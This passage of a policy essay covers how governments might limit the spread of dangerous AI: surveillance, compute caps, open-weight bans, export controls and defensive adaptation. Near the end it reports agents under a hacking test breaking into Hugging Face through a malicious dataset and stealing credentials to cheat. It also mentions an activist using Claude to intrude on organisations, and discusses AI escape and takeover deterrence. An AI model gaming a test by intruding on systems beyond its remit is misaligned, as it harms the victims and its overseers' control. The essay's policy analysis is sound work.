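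| Effect of a false alarm | Questions to a government, or at worst a pretext for war | An officer watching someone's private life, or a police raid |
| Effect of a miss | A state may get closer to a bomb, often over years | One person may cause a disaster the same day |

The number of errors also rises. If the software wrongly flagged each of the world's 8 billion people only once in a hundred years, officers would still have to deal with 80 million false alarms a year.

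Bostrom did not recommend issuing the tags. He chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of how governments could abuse such a system, and warned that even building one and leaving it switched off would create a risk of tyranny. He claims that the hypothesis gives people one reason to want stronger policing and global governance, and that they must weigh that reason against the dangers. In *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, a later Aeon essay written with a colleague, he calls the truth of the hypothesis an "open question", though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

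### Objections to watching everyone

The most serious objection is that surveillance and global governance could be as dangerous as the threats they are meant to prevent. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* opposes both on these grounds. A reader replied that Bostrom discusses the downsides himself and would agree that totalitarianism poses an enormous risk. The essay's author partly agreed, conceding that some of the wording was sloppy and that Bostrom was giving one reason for surveillance, not an overall verdict in its favour.

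That makes Bostrom's argument fairer, but it doesn't settle how the reasons balance. A government that could see everything its citizens did could stop a terrorist, but it could also stop every strike, leak and protest that might remove it from power. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson complains that Bostrom searches the distant future for new benefits of strong governance but doesn't search as hard for new harms. Hanson also doubts that technology has been making the world more vulnerable to small groups. The lone activist who used Claude to get inside at least 14 organisations is some evidence that it has, although those organisations survived.

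*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This is surely true, but if one person in a million did, there would be about 8,000 of them. The objection is stronger when the technology is hard to use, because most of the 8,000 would then fail. It also doesn't cover builders who cause a disaster by accident. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* also questions whether we have to assume that technology will keep developing, and some of the people who fear AI most have drafted a plan to stop one part of that development.

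The tag would also have more trouble detecting a dangerous AI agent than an easy nuke. Someone setting up an easy nuke would have to handle metal and glass in front of the camera, while someone starting an agent might only type one sentence. The tag could film the screen, but the software would have to work out what a program on another machine was going to do. Monitoring computers would make more sense than monitoring people, though the loss of privacy could be similar if the computers are in people's homes.

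### From a few laboratories to home computers

As a dangerous capability gets cheaper, an agency that wants to keep it rare would have to extend enforcement in steps. It would not have to go straight from inspecting a dozen companies to inspecting everybody.

| Who the agency must watch | Rough number | When this becomes necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratories | About a dozen | From the start, while training a dangerous model costs $100 million or more |
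| Owners of data centres | Probably thousands | When training costs between about $500,000 and $100 million, so that newcomers can pay |
| Cloud customers | Millions of accounts | When people can rent enough computing power to train or run a dangerous model, for perhaps hundreds of dollars a day |
| Owners of ordinary computers | Tens of millions or more | When a dangerous model runs on a gaming graphics card |

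The boundaries and most of the numbers are rough guesses. The prices deliberately mix training costs with running costs, because once somebody publishes or leaks a model's weights, only the cost of running it matters.

Suppose nobody publishes anything and a dangerous model costs $100 million to train. If training costs fall 3.9-fold a year, the cost reaches $500,000 in about four years and $5,000, the price of a good home computer, in a little over seven. At a catch-up rate of 13-fold a year (10-fold from better methods and 1.3-fold from cheaper chips), the cost reaches those levels in about two and four years. If Josephson is right that many improvements help only large training runs, the last part of the fall will be slower.

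Publishing the weights bypasses most of this, because the agency then has to watch everyone who can afford to run the model. This has already happened with hacking. GLM-5.3 can produce working attacks on Firefox, and a small company or a prosperous criminal can afford a server that can hold it. If small models continue to catch up with larger ones within a year, models that run on gaming cards could have similar hacking skills in 2027, though perhaps not for long attacks.

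Knowledge of how to make pathogens may be at an earlier stage. OpenAI judged in 2025 that even a maliciously trained gpt-oss did not give novices enough help to count as high-risk, and developers can still filter such knowledge out of new models. Inspecting laboratories could therefore still be enough to control one capability when it is no longer enough for another.

Consent to monitoring weakens as enforcement moves from laboratories to home computers. A laboratory can negotiate the terms of an inspection, and a data centre operator can accept inspectors as a condition of buying chips. Cloud customers agree to monitoring when they open an account, usually without reading the terms. The owner of a home computer has not agreed to any monitoring, so an enforcement agency would need a search warrant, or software on her machine that reports what she runs.

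### A written plan for stopping before the last step

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose rules intended to make those last steps unnecessary. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every other country.

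The draft agreement would ban any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban would have prohibited both DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5 × 10^24.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would find existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and surprise inspections. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would hardly affect ordinary households.

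The two limits support each other. If each chip does about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 chips take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. A secret builder who stayed below the chip limit could therefore break the training limit, but only slowly.

Better methods would gradually undo this. Scher and colleagues make the usual assumption that the FLOP needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, and they note that the size of cluster inspectors must monitor falls at the same rate. Both limits would therefore have to drop to a third of their level each year to give the same protection.

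| Years from the start | Training run to prohibit | Largest cluster to leave unmonitored, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.2 |

A top gaming card has very roughly a fifth of an H100's computing power for this kind of work, so after four years the rule for clusters would cover computers in people's homes. If the fall were tenfold each year, which is closer to the estimates for catching up, this would happen in less than two years.

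Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and say that doing so would certainly not be morally desirable. They therefore want to stop further improvement by restricting research on more capable general AI, with exceptions for applications such as self-driving cars. They also worry about sudden jumps, since the transformer alone may have been worth about two years of ordinary progress.

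The research rules already require watching people. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. That is far fewer than own a computer, and most of them have known employers. Governments would interview them, gather intelligence and protect whistleblowers. But inspectors can't physically measure ideas, and a researcher may not need a large laboratory to write down a good one.

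They also answer the objection that the plan would help authoritarians. They argue that without an agreement, a private company will probably build superintelligence, leaving between one and ten people in control of it. That answer is reasonable for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but much less persuasive for someone who doesn't, because they would be accepting certain surveillance to prevent an uncertain danger.

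Most of what a small builder does today would remain legal under the draft. Someone could run Kimi K3 on ten data-centre chips, well within the limit of 16. Removing a model's refusals takes far less than 10^22 FLOP, as does distillation of the kind Kang and colleagues did on four chips. Scher and colleagues designed the agreement to prevent superintelligence, not to limit the spread of present-day agents. They warn that if a model is already dangerous to run, governments will also need more invasive controls on inference. Some models already seem dangerous to run because they can be used for hacking.

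### Could governments ban open weights?

Banning open-weight models would be another way to avoid watching home computers. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that the American and Chinese governments had both signalled plans to restrict such models. That same week, according to *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (The News International, 2026), both signed a statement with 19 other Asia-Pacific economies supporting open-source AI with "strong security assurance". That phrase is vague enough to allow either restricting open models or supporting them.

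In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers and two co-authors (2026) ask what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on which act the ban forbids, because very different numbers of people publish a model, host one, use one in business or keep a private copy.

Publishing model weights is the easiest step to control. Only a few developers release strong models, and their governments know where to find them. A rule against publishing the weights of dangerous models would resemble nuclear safeguards, and would need China's agreement for the same reason that safeguards need the agreement of nuclear states. Governments can also identify hosting companies, but those companies would have to find the many converted copies that other people upload.

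American courts might object even to this limited rule. They presume that orders blocking publication in advance are unconstitutional, and they have not settled whether a model's weights count as protected speech.

Business use is harder to regulate. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to an American company that runs one on its own servers, to a version that an American start-up has improved, or to a copy in Europe. It cites a letter from the start-up investor Y Combinator and others, which reports that nearly half of the founders surveyed used open-weight models in their products. Such companies would probably obey a ban, and it would hurt their business. The essay recommends that governments regulate "conduct, not code", and points out that earlier campaigns against strong encryption and Bitcoin never led to an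 outright ban in the United States. But prosecution usually comes after the harm, so this approach suits fraud much better than the release of a pathogen.

Enforcing a ban on private copies would mean monitoring people. Kimi K3's weights fit on an ordinary hard drive, and no inspector can tell from outside a house whether a drive there holds them. A law against possession could still deter many people, because most don't want to risk prison to keep a model. It would have the least effect on criminals and spies, the people it most needs to reach.

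Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* quotes the reporter Tony Peng's view that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate users. The article still calls for a ban on models that fail a safety review, because otherwise a developer could fail the review and release the model anyway. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) instead recommends making market access depend on passing tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. Either approach could work on developers who want American customers.

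People also disagree about when to act. Astral Codex Ten argues that open weights probably can't last in the long term, but favours waiting until this is obvious over spending political effort on a ban now. It also reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Waiting lets governments see whether the danger is real before they take something useful away from millions of people. But a ban on publishing can only cover future models, so people would keep their copies of any dangerous model released in the meantime.

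## Can chokepoints and defences replace watching everyone?

A government that doesn't want to monitor home computers could control the companies that builders depend on, use the time before a capability spreads to prepare for it, or pay for defences strong enough to contain hostile agents. How well each works depends on how many builders there are and how much any one of them can do.

### Where builders depend on a few companies

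A chokepoint is a stage of supply that involves few enough people or organisations for someone to monitor it. Enriched uranium is the classic example, but even there enforcement took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, according to an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute.

The supply of AI agents has four possible chokepoints. The counts in the table are rough.

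| Chokepoint | Who holds it | Smallest builder it can stop | Who gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | One manufacturer, TSMC, for most AI chips, and a handful of designers | One that needs hundreds of chips | Anyone who needs only ten, or can use Chinese chips |
| Cloud companies | A few giants and probably hundreds of smaller firms | A large customer whose owners they can identify | Small customers, and anyone with their own machines |
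| Sites that host weights | One dominant site outside China, Hugging Face, and a few others | One that doesn't have a copy yet | Anyone with a copy |
| Owners of closed models | Three dominant firms and a few smaller ones | A single account | Anyone with open or stolen weights |

Insiders get past all four, because their employer already has the chips and the model.

### Chips and the data centres that rent them out

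The United States controls AI chips mainly through export licences. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that suppliers already needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to a company from China or another restricted country wherever it operated. But a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in someone else's data centre, as the four engineers who flew to Malaysia did.

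The Commerce Department released a rule on 16 November 2026 that is meant to close that gap. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company from a restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is roughly the trillions of operations it can do each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000, and the threshold is about 750 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure and lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among the restricted countries.

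The rule makes data centres find out who owns their customers. If a data centre won't share that information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Suppliers also need licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government thinks buyers are more likely to pass chips on. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), and data centres that already serve restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence.

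The engineers in Malaysia would probably have needed a licensed data centre under this rule. At the usual eight chips per server, their 300 servers would have held about 2,400 chips, more than three times the threshold if those were H100s.

A company that stays just below the threshold can still train a large model or run many agents. If each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second, 750 chips reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days, and could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in about two months. With 141 GB of memory each, 750 chips could hold 75 copies of Kimi K3, and each copy could serve many agents at once. The rule adds up the chips in data centres that share work, but seems to let a company rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres. Training one large model that way would be awkward, but running separate agents would be fine.

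The rule also covers only companies from restricted countries, so it doesn't apply to a French activist, an American hobbyist or a criminal gang in an unrestricted country. An earlier US proposal would have made cloud companies report some of their foreign customers' training runs, but it never took effect.

Some chips will also reach restricted companies illegally. The Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China.

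Chip controls can slow down the few dozen states and companies that want to train a frontier model. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks this is a realistic goal because training at the frontier may take hundreds of thousands of the best chips. But in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she calls the same controls useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement. Once a few hundred chips can train a dangerous model, or about ten can run one, controlling chips is no longer enough. This has already happened for hacking, since GLM-5.3 fits on a single server.

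### Who can withhold a model?

Controlling models directly is more precise than controlling chips, but it has to happen early, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the danger from open weights if governments choose the right chokepoints.

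Hosting sites are a weak chokepoint for that reason. If Hugging Face removed a dangerous model, people with copies could still share it through peer-to-peer software. Even Kimi K3, at 1,400 GB, would be inconvenient but possible to copy that way. Controlling hosts is therefore not enough if even one person with a copy is willing to share it, no matter how few people can build such models.

Hosts also face few rules. The November chip rule removed an export control on the weights of closed models. The government had never enforced that control, and it exempted open weights. An essay in Lawfare describes US plans to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, but these are not yet rules. China's proposed export licences would apply before a developer publishes a model, the only time when control can be complete.

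The owner of a closed model has much more control, because every request passes through the owner's machines. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes most export controls on AI, argues that policymakers should pay more attention to the companies that provide access to models. These companies can ban one account without affecting the others.

The US government used this chokepoint much less precisely in June 2026. Khawam explains that the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

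The order came in an unpublished letter, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A second letter two weeks later exempted some trusted partners. Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions.

It isn't clear that the law allows this. An essay in the Harvard Law Review compares using a hosted model with using ordinary software. Under the export rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export, even though a skilled programmer might be able to reconstruct the source code from it. Extracting a model's abilities from its answers seems similar.

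The episode also showed how customers could get around the order. In mid-June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights, so anyone who had lost access to Claude could download it. It was a weaker model, but a US government order could not cut off access to it. Distillation is another way around model owners. According to The Straits Times, US officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments.

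Owners of closed models can control what millions of weak builders do with them if their screening is good enough. They lose that control once even one developer publishes an open model that reaches the dangerous level. In hacking skills, open models have recently taken about four to seven months to match closed ones.

### Using the lag to prepare

Those months could still be useful, even if nobody can keep a capability rare indefinitely. Toner compares trying to do so to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where bombs needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to investigate anyone with enough land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium.

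Toner instead proposes treating the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. This is close to what Heim and Pilz call a critical period. Defenders might use it to train staff at power and water companies, build new security tools with the best models, screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment or prepare to produce vaccines quickly. Toner offers these only as examples and says she is no expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. Many of these measures don't require AI.

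She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the release of open models with new dangerous abilities, and researchers can get better at predicting those abilities before they arrive. If F is the warning before the best model reaches a capability, L is the lag before the capability spreads, and T is the time defenders need, then they are unprepared for

T − (F + L)

With three months' warning and a six-month lag, defenders who need a year to do their work are exposed for three months. Another three months of warning or lag would close the gap.

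Toner doesn't estimate T, but Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* has some figures for software. It found that organisations took about 55 days after a fix became available to repair half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using. About 8% of the flaws were still open after a year. So a lag of four to seven months is enough for most organisations to install existing fixes, though not for the slowest.

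Publishing a repair can also help attackers. In Epoch AI's Firefox test, the fastest attack took 12 hours. Systems are exposed to this kind of attack from the time a repair is published until it is installed, and a lag of several months between models doesn't help defenders. Hospitals have been too slow to install repairs even when the attackers were human. Microsoft repaired a flaw in Windows in March 2017, and 59 days later the WannaCry ransomware used the flaw to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts.

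Biology may need a longer buffer. The first Covid-19 vaccines were the fastest ever developed, but still took almost eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation in Britain. Vaccinating most people took longer. Measures that don't depend on knowing the pathogen, such as DNA screening and stocks of masks, could be ready sooner if governments started early. Toner thought in 2025 that it was already time to start, because the evidence suggested that models would soon be able to help novices make known pathogens.

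The buffer can also disappear unexpectedly. Toner worries that someone might discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 was a jump of this kind. She also doubts that adaptation would work if several new dangers arrived within a few years, along with economic disruption and international crises.

Insiders never have to wait for the buffer to end, and states that rent closed models rarely have to. To prepare for either group, defenders have only any warning they get before the model exists.

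*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given spread of a given capability, and recommends it partly because restricting AI gets harder as developers multiply. Each new builder adds to an enforcement agency's work, but a hospital that has repaired a security flaw is safe from that flaw however many people try to exploit it. Adaptation is not enough when a capability spreads before defenders are ready, or when no affordable preparation would prevent a catastrophe.

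Toner limits her argument to people who misuse AI. She is much less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, because nobody has experience of machines more capable than people.

### Can AI services contain hostile agents?

Drexler is more hopeful about machines that escape control. In his 2019 report, he argued that a well-prepared world could live alongside superintelligent agents that don't share human values. He reasoned that if people can develop very capable services without building general agents, they can use those services to prepare first, while there is no hostile agent to interfere.

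In the preparation he described, one set of AI systems would invent attacks and another would design defences against them. The simulations would deliberately favour the attackers, and the defenders would compensate with far greater resources. Society would then build the defences that had worked, with a wide margin of safety, before anyone needed them. After that, it would monitor what potentially dangerous actors could physically do and intervene when necessary.

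Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence might have "superpowers" in areas such as hacking and strategy. Drexler pointed out that, by Bostrom's definition, an agent has a superpower only if it is substantially better at something than the rest of civilisation combined. An agent that would amaze people today might therefore be weak in a world full of equally capable defensive services. Drexler also noted that some operating systems already come with mathematical proofs of their security.

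In his 2018 talk, Drexler also argued that anyone who wants to take over the world must at some point overthrow the government of China, which would come after anybody who made a credible attempt. If several great powers have strong AI services, each should expect the others to stop it from taking over, which should deter it from trying.

This kind of deterrence could work on states, which have a lot to lose and can't easily hide. It would fail if one state secretly got far enough ahead, for instance through a breakthrough in chips, or if a state's own security services told it that whoever struck first would win. It also does little about a hobbyist nobody can identify, or an agent that doesn't care about punishment.

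Drexler called his account an abstract sketch and admitted that it leaves open how the world would reach the state he describes. Events since then have weakened his main assumption. A service and an agent can share the same weights, so hostile agents appeared at about the same time as the services that might defend against them, and nobody had a long, undisturbed period to prepare.

Drexler's plan still includes continuous surveillance, but of physical capabilities such as factories and laboratories rather than everything people say and do. He thought well-designed defences would need only mild restrictions, but crude ones might require strong interventions or tight limits on what people can own. If a dangerous agent can run on a gaming computer, it is hard to see how the surveillance could leave out people's homes.

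### If attack is cheaper than defence

Drexler's defenders also need to be able to afford their advantage. Suppose that N hostile builders each spend b dollars a year on attacks, and that it takes k dollars of defence to cancel out one dollar of attack. A yearly defence budget of D is enough as long as

D > k × N × b

An agent running nonstop on rented GLM-5.2 costs about $18,000 a year. If 100,000 hostile builders each ran one and k were 10, defence would cost about $18 billion a year. This would be affordable, since the research firm Gartner estimated that the world spent $213 billion on information security in 2025. Defence would take up all $213 billion if there were about 1.2 million such builders, or 120,000 if k were 100. A single state that spent $2 billion a year on attacks would add as much to the cost of defence as roughly 110,000 such builders.

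Nobody has measured k, and it probably varies widely. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to find them all, which raises k. But when Mozilla repairs a flaw in Firefox, the repair protects every user who installs it, which lowers k. Hospitals and factories probably have the highest k because their old equipment is hard to update.

The formula also assumes that society can survive the attacks that succeed. Defences against a pathogen that could kill millions would have to work nearly every time, so they might stop being enough as soon as there are a few capable builders.

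### Hugging Face's defence in July 2026

Even a large budget is of little use to defenders who can't get a suitable model when they need it. Hugging Face had this problem when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. According to OpenAI, the agents were taking a hacking test and looking for secret information that would help them cheat. They got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through several of the company's computer clusters over a weekend.

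Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI system for sorting security alerts flagged the intrusion. To find out what the agents had done, staff first tried to use leading closed models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reports that the closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

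Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Its staff used the model to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen passwords left the company. OpenAI confirms that this work had already begun when its staff made contact.

The case is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders, and that an open model can help them. It is also encouraging that GLM-5.2 was good enough even though the attacking agents ran on stronger models, including an unreleased one. A defender that controls the machines and has a complete record of what happened may not always need the best model.

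The incident is weaker evidence that defensive services can prevent an attack. The agents were inside the clusters for a weekend and obtained some internal data before Hugging Face removed them. They were trying to cheat on a test, and an agent trying to destroy data could have done much more harm in the same time.

Hugging Face says the case is not an argument against safeguards on closed models. It advises other companies to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to have it ready before an attack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives similar advice and recommends testing any closed model on real malicious material beforehand. Owners of closed models could solve part of the problem by approving defenders in advance, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for some organisations.

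Few organisations could do what Hugging Face did, because it had its own AI hardware and staff who work with open models every day. A small hospital, which has neither, would probably have to hire a security company that runs the model for many customers, and give that company access to its network before anything goes wrong.
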